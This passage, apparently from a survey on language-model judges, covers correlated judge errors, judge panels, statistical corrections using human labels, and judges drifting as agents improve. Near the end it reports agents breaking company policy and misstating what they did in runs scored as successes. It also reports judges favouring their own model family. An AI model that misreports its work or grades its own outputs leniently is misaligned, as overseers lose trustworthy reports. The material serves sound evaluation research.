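In both cases, the judge gives the wrong verdict on the 20 questions it gets wrong itself, so its accuracy as a judge is 80%. The overlap changes the direction of its mistakes. When the errors are independent, most of these wrong verdicts reject right answers, and the score is 12 points too low. When the errors are shared, most of them accept wrong answers, and the score is 10 points too high. The two models then also agree on 90% of the questions, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the answers are right.

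When a question has more than two possible answers, the judge and the model it grades can choose different wrong answers, and the judge would then reject the model's answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

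Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models will agree on a right answer that is marked wrong. Some wrong options are also tempting to people and models alike. Even if these explanations are correct, an evaluator still needs a judge that catches the tempting mistakes.

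Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one strong model at a time as the key for grading the others, much as in the example. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In ordinary use, a judge also reads the answer it is grading and may revise its own answer, correctly or incorrectly, so the size of the effect may differ.

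Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 27 used only GPT-family models as judges, and only two of the 49 tested for self-preference. If a GPT model misses a drug interaction in its advice, a GPT judge may miss it too. The harm depends on how many of the judged models were GPT models or close relatives. Using another company's model as the judge would reduce the risk, but results from Kim and colleagues suggest that some would remain.

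### Panels of judges

Some evaluators take a majority vote among judges from different companies, hoping that the judges will make different mistakes and outvote each other's errors. This works reasonably well against self-preference, because a model that favours itself has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from five families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following criteria and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. It didn't eliminate the bias, and most of the improvement came from including good judges, with less coming from diversity.

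A panel gives much less protection against errors that its members share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the panel was right on about 94%. On three other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

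That comparison slightly understates the benefit of panels, because nobody can identify the best judge without trusted labels. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel gained four or five points over a judge chosen at random.

Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

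Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. For numerical scores, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of effective votes. An average over these nine judges would therefore have about 68% of a single judge's error, compared with 33% if the judges were independent.

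Averaging several judges' scores reduces only the part of the error that differs between judges. Suppose five judges all add eight points to an answer because it sounds confident, and each also makes an independent error of around five points. Averaging shrinks the independent errors to about two points but leaves the eight points unchanged. If the judges add the same eight points to every answer, the bias can't be detected from correlations, because a constant offset doesn't change them.

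Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three highest correlations were all between families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9, as did asking the judges to reason first. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel, except for one unstable method that closed more on one set of items but did worse than a simple majority on another.

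Part of the overlap may come from the human labels used as the standard rather than from the judges. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, and nine judges can be "wrong" together on an item where 45 of the 100 people agreed with them. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same kind of overlap between language models and specialised decision models used as judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The possible causes listed in that paper include shared training, disagreement among the human raters and unwritten conventions.

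Disagreement within a panel is still a useful warning. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 63.1% of the 681 items where the judges were split and on 90.9% of the 319 where they were unanimous. If people reviewed all the split items, they could correct about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. On the other 29 or so, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer, and the votes can't distinguish these items from those the judges unanimously got right. To estimate how common such errors are, people also have to check a random sample of the unanimous items.

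## Correcting a judged score with a human-labelled sample

Evaluators can have people grade a random sample of the answers a judge has graded, to see how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They can then use those rates to estimate what the score would have been if people had graded every answer.

### How a judge's errors distort a score

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer. Let *t* be the judged model's true accuracy, *s* the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and *c* its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The answers it passes include right ones, which make up s × t of the total, and wrong ones, which make up (1 − c) × (1 − t). The expected score is therefore:

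judged score = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this gives:

| True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

The weakest model gains 22 points because it gives many wrong answers that the judge can mistakenly accept. The strongest model loses six points because nearly all its answers are right, so most of the judge's mistakes are right answers marked wrong. At a true accuracy of 0.75, the two kinds of error cancel, so the judged score is correct even though the judge misgrades 15% of the answers.

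Collecting the terms in *t* gives (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × t. The judged gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1. That factor is 0.6 here, so the true gap of 70 points between the weakest and strongest models appears as 42. The models stay in the right order as long as the judge has the same error rates on all of them. The same formula applies to win rates, with *t* as the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given model.

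### Inverting the formula

Solving for *t* gives a corrected estimate:

corrected accuracy = (judged score + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the judged score of 0.60, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, which is the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

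In practice, evaluators don't know *s* and *c*. They have to estimate them from answers that both people and the judge have graded, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. If the judge grades *n* answers, and the human-labelled set has *m₁* right answers and *m₀* wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

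Here *p* is the judged score. The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty in the judged score, in the specificity and in the sensitivity.

Suppose the example judge grades 1,000 answers and passes 60% of them, and people have labelled 100 answers as right and 100 as wrong. A 95% interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from 0.57 to 0.63 and misses the true value of 0.50. The corrected interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, which contains the true value but is more than three times as wide. Having the judge grade a million answers would narrow it only to about 0.41 to 0.59, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

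The correction fails as s + c approaches 1, because the denominator approaches 0. When s + c equals 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, as a judge that passes everything does, so its score does not depend on the true accuracy. When s + c is just above 1, the formula multiplies small sampling errors by a large number. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the corrected interval in the example would cover every accuracy from 0 to 1.

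Some judges are this weak in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The estimate of s + c was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.25, so the judge may have been no better than guessing. The interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

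### Lee and colleagues' interval and how to divide the labels

Lee and colleagues calculate their interval from this variance after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind *s* and *c*, so that a judge with no observed mistakes isn't treated as perfect. They also cut off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy where the judge's errors cancel.

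They then tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini judging comparisons that involved six models from 2023. With human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to tell a win rate of 50% from one of 55%.

Some ways of dividing the human labels between right and wrong answers give narrower intervals. Lee and colleagues recommend about this ratio:

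m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − c) / (1 − s)]

For the example judge, the square root is √3, or about 1.73. With 200 labels and a judged score of 0.42, the rule assigns about 141 labels to wrong answers and 59 to right ones. With a judged score of 0.84, it assigns 50 to wrong answers and 150 to right ones. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so an imprecise estimate of specificity adds little error to its corrected score. For the model with a judged score of 0.84, when the judge has scored very many answers, the interval narrows from about ±0.09 with an equal split to ±0.075 with the unequal one.

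To find the ratio, they suggest starting with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers. But nobody knows which answers are right until someone has graded them, so finding 141 wrong ones may mean grading many more than 200, unless the evaluators already have a labelled collection to choose from.

The total number of labels needed can also be higher than in the paper's main example, where about 200 are enough for an interval narrower than 0.10. The judged score in that example is 0.30, which corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, so about half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. With the same judge and a true accuracy of 0.5, the variance formula implies that about 640 labels are needed for an interval that narrow.

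Correcting the judge's score can even give a less precise estimate than using the human grades alone. If people grade 200 random answers from a model with a true accuracy of 0.5, the average of their grades has a 95% interval of about ±0.07. Using the same 200 grades to correct the example judge gives ±0.09, even with unlimited judged answers. The interval is wider because the inversion formula uses the human grades only to estimate *s* and *c*, and not to estimate the share of right answers directly.

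Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula beats human grading alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% even when the true accuracy is 0.5, the most favourable case. If both are 90%, the judge helps for true accuracies between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the verdicts were easier.

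### Combining the judge's grades with human ones

Another method has the judge grade every answer and people grade a random subset. It then adds the average difference between the two on that subset to the judge's overall mean:

estimate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human grade − judge's grade) on the subset

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers, and people grade 200 of them chosen at random. People pass 104 of the 200 (52%), and the judge passes 123 (61.5%). The human pass rate on the sample is 9.5 percentage points below the judge's, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 60 − 9.5 = 50.5%. This is lower than the human figure of 52% because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many right answers.

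Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, it has a lower variance than the inversion formula for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. Prediction-powered inference also works unchanged for numerical ratings. With rating categories, the inversion formula needs enough human labels in each category to estimate how often the judge gives each possible rating to items that belong in that category.

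With many judged answers, the method needs fewer human labels than human grading alone if the difference between human and judge grades varies less than the human grades do. For pass/fail grades, the variance of the difference is the share of disagreements minus the square of the judge's bias. At a true accuracy of 0.5, the example judge disagrees with people on 20% of answers and has a bias of 0.10, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the human grades. The method therefore needs about 24% fewer human labels for the same precision.

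At a true accuracy of 0.9, using the same judge makes the estimate less precise. The judge disagrees with people on 12% of answers and has a bias of −0.06, so the variance of the difference between its grades and the human grades is about 0.116, while the variance of the human grades alone is only 0.09. The human grades vary little because nearly all the answers are right, so a few of them already give a fairly precise estimate.

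A tuned version avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean on the subset + λ × (judge's mean on all answers − judge's mean on the subset)

A weight of 1 gives the simple method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. When there are many judged answers, using the best weight reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of grades. If the judge is useless, the best weight is 0, so the estimate uses only the human grades and doesn't become unstable as the inversion formula does.

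For the example judge, 200 random human labels and very many judged answers, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | True accuracy 0.5 | True accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±0.069 | ±0.042 |
| Inversion formula | ±0.089 | ±0.074 |
| Judge's mean plus average difference | ±0.060 | ±0.047 |
| Tuned version | ±0.055 | ±0.036 |

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and they treated a random 10% as the human-labelled subset. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and repeated the test over 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average for the tuned method, 0.35 to 0.44 for the simple one and 0.76 to 0.96 for the inversion formula. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, a 90% interval around the raw judged score never contained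 the true win rate.

The tuned method did best, but using the judges seems to have saved few or no human labels. Averaging about 45 human votes without a judge would give an interval about 0.25 wide. The judges' s + c ranged from 1.14 to 1.46. For win rates near 50%, that implies a saving of only about 2% to 21% of the labels, which the extra uncertainty from such a small sample could cancel out.

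Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge's pass/fail grades are correct no more often than the judged model's answers, no method that removes the judge's bias can save more than half of the human labels, however many answers the judge grades. This limit applies even to a judge that is right 93% of the time if the judged model is right at least as often. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, larger savings occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

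### Planning the number of human grades

Evaluators usually collect some human grades, report how well the judge agrees with them, and then rely on the judge alone. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes including the human grades in the final estimate and deciding in advance how many to collect. The judge grades every item, and people then grade a random subset.

Let *n\** be the number of human grades a study would need without a judge, *N* the number of items the judge grades and *n* the number that people also grade. *R²* is the share of the variation in human grades that the judge's grades predict. Kim's formula can be rearranged as:

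1/n\* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

If a study would need 200 human grades without a judge and R² is 0.70, it can get the same precision from 65 human grades with 2,000 judged items, or about 92 with 400. Adding judged items helps less and less, because the number of human grades required can't fall below n\* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach with pass/fail grades. If half the answers are right, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 92% each. The example judge has an R² of about 0.38, so the same study would need about 130 human grades.

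Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study before they can use the formula. If the pilot gives 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the study with 65 human grades and 2,000 judged items is as precise as one with about 126 human grades, not the intended 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of R².

People can also grade more of the items on which the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human grades well on one group of 500 items (R² = 0.8) and poorly on another (R² = 0.3). In the most efficient design, people grade 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Grading 150 from the first and 45 from the second is no more precise, although it takes more than twice as many human grades. However, Kim found that dividing the human grades in this way saved at most 12.9% compared with sampling both groups at the same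 rate, and little more than 2% when the judge's reliability differed less between the groups.

### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit, for example whether fewer than 10% of its responses are unsafe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such claims that accounts for the judge's errors.

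Their test converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of responses the judge flags. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. If exactly 10% of the responses are unsafe, the judge should flag 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5% of them. To pass, the flagged share must be far enough below 13.5% to allow for uncertainty in both the judged sample and the judge's estimated error rates. With 10,000 judged responses and 200 human-labelled ones, ten of them unsafe, the test supports the claim only if the judge flags fewer than about 10.6%. This margin keeps the chance of wrongly approving a model at about 5%.

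Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when this test is more likely than human grades alone to approve a model that meets the limit. If 5% of the model's responses are unsafe, the judge in the example doesn't meet that condition, and the test does worse with it than with the 200 human grades alone. If the judge flagged only 2% of safe responses instead of 5%, the test would do slightly better than human grades alone. The false-alarm rate matters so much because 95% of the responses are safe.

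In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chat responses, the test kept wrongful approvals near 5%. With a good judge, it approved more of the models that met the limit than a test using human grades alone, but with a poor judge it approved fewer. Methods based on prediction-powered inference often did better than the test, particularly with poor judges. All of these methods did much worse than an ideal version given the judge's exact error rates, so much of the shortfall comes from having to estimate those rates. The 5% guarantee relies on approximations that become less accurate when the human sample contains very few failures.

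### What the corrections assume

Every method here assumes that the human-labelled answers represent the answers being scored, but the methods differ in what must match. Prediction-powered inference needs the average difference between human and judge grades to be the same in both sets, which is true, apart from sampling error, when the labelled answers are a random subset of those being scored. The inversion formula needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same, so it can work even if the labelled set has a different share of right answers.

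Suppose the labels come from an older, harder set of questions on which only 25% of the answers were right. The example judge would have passed 45% of those answers, an average difference of −0.20. For a new judged score of 0.60, where the true accuracy is 0.50, the difference method gives 0.40 and the inversion formula gives 0.50. Lee and colleagues chose the inversion formula for this reason, despite its higher variance. But wrong answers to harder questions may also be harder to detect, which would lower the judge's specificity and make the inversion formula wrong too.

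If the judge makes more mistakes on long answers than on short ones, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the score for each group separately and then combining the results. Reusing labels collected on one model's answers to correct another model's score is risky, because the judge may have different error rates on the two. Evaluators also shouldn't use the same labels to choose the best of several judges and then to correct its score, because the chosen judge will tend to look more accurate on those labels than it is.

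The methods also treat the human labels as correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people accept all of those but also one in ten of the wrong ones. The human score is then 55%, and all the methods move the judged score towards 55%. Collecting more labels only narrows the interval around that figure. If people and the judge overlook the same flaw, their grades agree and the methods don't detect the error.

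Some tasks may have no single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that evaluators usually combine several people's ratings into one "gold" label per item, although the criteria often have more than one valid interpretation. A score corrected with these labels estimates how often answers would pass under that way of combining ratings, and another reasonable way could give a different result.

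### How often papers make a correction

The evidence that corrections are rare comes mostly from general statements. Fiedler writes that it is common practice to report raw judge outputs without correction or confidence intervals. Feng and colleagues write that evaluators mostly treat a judge's verdicts as the truth, and Lee and colleagues write that evaluations typically omit confidence intervals. None of them counts papers. Their statements are also not fully independent, because Fiedler cites Lee and colleagues for the point.

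These corrections need answers that both the judge and people have graded, so the share of papers that compare the two is a rough upper limit on the share that correct the judge's score. Among the text-generation papers with a judge that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 37% made this comparison. Probably far fewer corrected the score, since researchers usually make the comparison to justify using the judge's raw scores.

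Readers can correct a judged score themselves if the paper reports a full table of human and judge verdicts, as the study of South Korean fire-safety questions does, but not if it reports only an agreement rate. A result from Dorner and colleagues implies that, when a model is right half the time, a judge that agrees with humans on 85% of answers could score it anywhere from 15 points too low to 15 points too high.

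Fiedler recommends that papers state whether a score is raw or corrected, which correction method they used and how many human labels it relied on. They should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and state which sources of uncertainty the score's intervals include. When s + c is close to 1, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

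## When the judge's error depends on the model being judged

Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor by having the same judge grade both. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the judged gap is smaller than the true one but favors the same model. But if the judge accepts a larger share of the new model's failures than of its predecessor's, the new model can score higher even when it is no better.

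*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that a single judge based on GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on which of four web agents it was judging. If the agents with the lowest and highest rates each succeeded at half of their tasks, and the judge accepted every success, it would score them at about 52% and 59%. A team that had validated the judge only on the agent with the 4.7% rate would have concluded that it rarely accepts failures.

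A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order if its errors depend on the model being judged. In the worst case that Dorner and colleagues describe, a judge with 85% agreement on each model reverses the order of two models almost 30 points apart.

### Web agents whose failures look like successes

Li used AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web agents' runs that experts have marked as successes or failures. The test set has 1,106 runs by four agents on 300 tasks. It includes verdicts from 15 automatic evaluators, 14 of which use a language model. The experts judged that the weakest agent, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded in 17% of its runs, and the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 33%.

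The judges made more mistakes on tasks that another agent had solved. The 14 model judges accepted 12.4% of failed runs on average when no other agent had solved the task, compared with 23% to 26% when at least one had.

Failures on solvable tasks may be near misses that resemble a solution, but Li cautions that the data don't establish this, because the number of other agents that solved a task describes the task, not the failed run. The tasks also came from several benchmarks with different success rates, and some of the "failures" may be successes the experts mislabelled. After Li adjusted for the agent and the source benchmark, the effect shrank by about half and was statistically clear for only four of the 15 evaluators.

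On the same tasks, all 15 evaluators accepted Claude's failures more often than the other agents' failures, by 5.0 points on average, and Llama's less often, by 6.7 points. Self-preference can't be the main reason, since even the evaluator based on Llama accepted Llama's failures less often. The differences are consistent with the agents' ability, but with only four agents, a match this close could be chance (p = 0.17).

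These patterns push an agent's overall false acceptance rate in opposite directions. The judges are lenient on tasks that other agents solve, and a weak agent fails many of these, which raises its rate. A strong agent fails fewer of them, but its rate is raised by failures that are more convincing than other agents' failures on the same task. The overall rate mixes both effects, so it doesn't measure how convincing an agent's failures are.

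### The same test with coding agents

Li then tested both patterns on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software bugs and tests check whether the fixes work. The data were 35 public submissions that used different models and settings in the same simple scaffold, each graded on 250 bugs. Three judges read the bug report and the proposed code change, called a patch, but couldn't run it.

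| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Correlation with the agent's success rate, on the same bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 0.87 |

On the same bugs, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling working patches from failed ones when the agent was stronger. Li later found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 bugs.

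Judges accepted failed patches 38 to 48 points less often for bugs that every other agent fixed than for bugs that no other agent fixed. Li had predicted the opposite, which is what happened on the web tasks. Near misses on solvable tasks therefore can't be a general explanation for judges' mistakes. One possible reason for the reversal is that a bad patch for an easy bug is easier to recognise.

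It is unclear why stronger agents' failures are more convincing. Faulty tests could be the reason, if they wrongly reject correct patches more often when the agent is stronger. To check this, Li gave GPT-5.5 the project's own fix and the tests, and had it review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. It rated 41 as correct, but these were no more common among the stronger agents' patches. People have not yet reviewed the patches.

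The judges in the main experiment didn't see the agents' descriptions of their work, which stronger agents might write more persuasively. When Li added each agent's closing message in a randomised test, acceptance of failed patches changed by only −1.5 to +0.6 points, with no clear effect for any judge. The submissions differ in many ways besides the agent's ability, so even the strong correlations don't show that making an agent more capable causes the judge to make more errors.

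### Judged improvements between versions

Claims of progress depend on comparing one version with the next. Li chose 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions before collecting any verdicts on the agents, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. On average, the judges overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points, whereas a judge with the same error rates on both versions would have understated it.

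In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the gain was 4.0 points on the tests (95% interval −1.2 to 8.9) and 10 to 16 points according to the judges. In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected.

These mistakes would be easy to overlook because the judges ranked the full set of 35 agents fairly well. The best agent fixed 77.6% of the bugs and the worst 20.0%, and a few points of bias don't hide a difference that large. But half of the 20 version pairs differed by less than five points.

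The number of wrong decisions is weaker evidence than the average overstatement. In Li's simulations, judges with the same error rates on every agent disagreed with the tests even more often, mostly because their errors made real differences look too small to be significant.

### Judges and error rates that go out of date

A team that has measured its judge's errors on an old model may want to use those rates to correct the new model's score. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive how far off the result will be. Let *t* be the new agent's true success rate, and *s* and *c* the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old and new agents. With plenty of data, the error in the corrected score is:

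[t × (s_new − s_old) + (1 − t) × (c_old − c_new)] / (s_old + c_old − 1)

In the example with two agents, the judge accepts every success, so only its specificity differs, at 0.953 for the first agent and 0.821 for the second. If the evaluators correct the second agent's score with the first agent's rates, the corrected score is too high by 0.5 × 0.132 / 0.953, or about 0.07. They would report 57% for an agent that succeeds half the time, and the false gap between the agents would grow from 6.6 to 6.9 points.

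With a weaker judge, the denominator is smaller, which magnifies differences in error rates more. In Li's coding data, the typical denominator was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge, so any difference was multiplied by roughly three to five. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and the average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. Sampling noise explains some of the increase, but in simulations where the judge treated all agents alike, the correction increased the error only 1.7-fold on average.

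Judges trained specifically for grading can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on four weaker models' answers to difficult mathematics problems, then tested them on five stronger models' answers. Each judge had to pick the right answer from two written by the same model. All nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

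Subtler mistakes by the stronger models could explain this, but the results also suggest that judges do worse on answers unlike those they trained on. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on the stronger models' answers instead, eight of the nine were less accurate on the weaker models' answers than on the stronger models'. All nine also became more accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so retraining with each new generation of models helps.

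### Reporting a range where labels are missing

Ameur and colleagues propose a protocol for grading a new agent when the human labels come mostly from other agents. They assume that the judge's error rates depend on features of the run, such as its length, the kind of task and the number of tool calls, but are the same for any two agents once these features and the true outcome are fixed. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges correctly identified 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get lower scores from these judges, although length may not cause the errors.

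Under this assumption, evaluators can sort the new agent's runs into groups by these features and correct each group separately. The protocol allows this correction only in groups where the labelled sample contains both successes and failures and the judge can tell them apart. In any other group, the success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

In one worked example, 20% of the new agent's runs fall in a group without usable labels. The other groups contribute 44.5 points to the overall success rate, and this group could add 0 to 20 more. The protocol reports a range from 44.5% to 64.5%, which contains the true rate of 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all the other runs would have given 43.1%, below the range. If two agents' ranges overlap, the protocol doesn't rank one above the other.

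The range can be valid but too wide to use. In a simulation with 48 groups, the groups with enough labels covered only 21% of the new agent's runs when there were 600 labels, and about 80% when there were 4,800. Li's results with coding agents cast doubt on the assumption, because false acceptance rose with the agents' ability even among patches for the same bug. Grouping runs by task and length might miss whatever makes the stronger agents' failures convincing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs, so it has the same problem of choosing the right groups.

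Ameur and colleagues recommend labelling a random sample of the new agent's own runs whenever the budget allows. The correction then works even if the judge's errors depend on unrecorded features. In the simulation with 48 groups, labelling 12% of the runs gave an average error of about 2 points, compared with 8 to 19 points for the correction by group. These results come from partly synthetic data, so the protocol still needs a test with live judges and agents.

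More verdicts from the judge can't replace those labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that pairwise comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for a feature, such as length, from a real difference in quality. On 48 sets of real judgments, every assumed size of the bias fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. If a new model writes longer answers and wins more often, someone has to check whether the answers are better.

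### When the standard is wrong

To measure how a judge's errors vary between agents, researchers need to know which runs succeeded. On benchmarks for agents that operate a computer, they usually learn this from a script that checks the final state or answer, and the script may be wrong.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the scorer failed to recognize this. In seven more (4.7%), the task was broken. For example, one task was to give the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong.

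| Benchmark | Runs audited | Successes scored as failures | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

If researchers compared a model judge with the script, they would count its correct acceptance of any of those 16 runs as a false acceptance. Li's web results avoid this problem because they use expert verdicts, but the coding results depend on tests.

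Grading by script instead of by a model can also distort comparisons between agents. If 10.7% of every agent's recorded failures were really successes, an agent that scored 50% would have a true score of about 55%, and one that scored 80% would have a true score of about 82%. The sample is too small to show whether the rate is the same for weak and strong agents. Dong and colleagues also checked only recorded failures, so they can't tell how many recorded successes were wrong or whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

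Agents sometimes break rules in runs that a benchmark records as successes. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, mainly checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) counted a τ-bench run as a success only if the agent had also followed company policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

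| Agent | Retail tasks, before and after the procedure check | Airline tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes failed the check, depending on the agent and the domain, and Mistral fell from second place to third on the retail tasks. The judge for this check was GPT-5, which was also one of the agents. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had disqualified and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the disqualifications for each agent. That review couldn't reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed, so it doesn't rule out that GPT-5 was lenient towards its own runs.

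In Li's study, the ranking of two models depended on whether outcome or procedure was graded. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the database check but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The written policy forbids an agent to call a tool and message the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about seven times in a typical successful conversation, while GPT-4o did it about once in every two successful conversations. The database check doesn't test for this, but the judge was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successes and in none of those for rejecting GPT-4o's.

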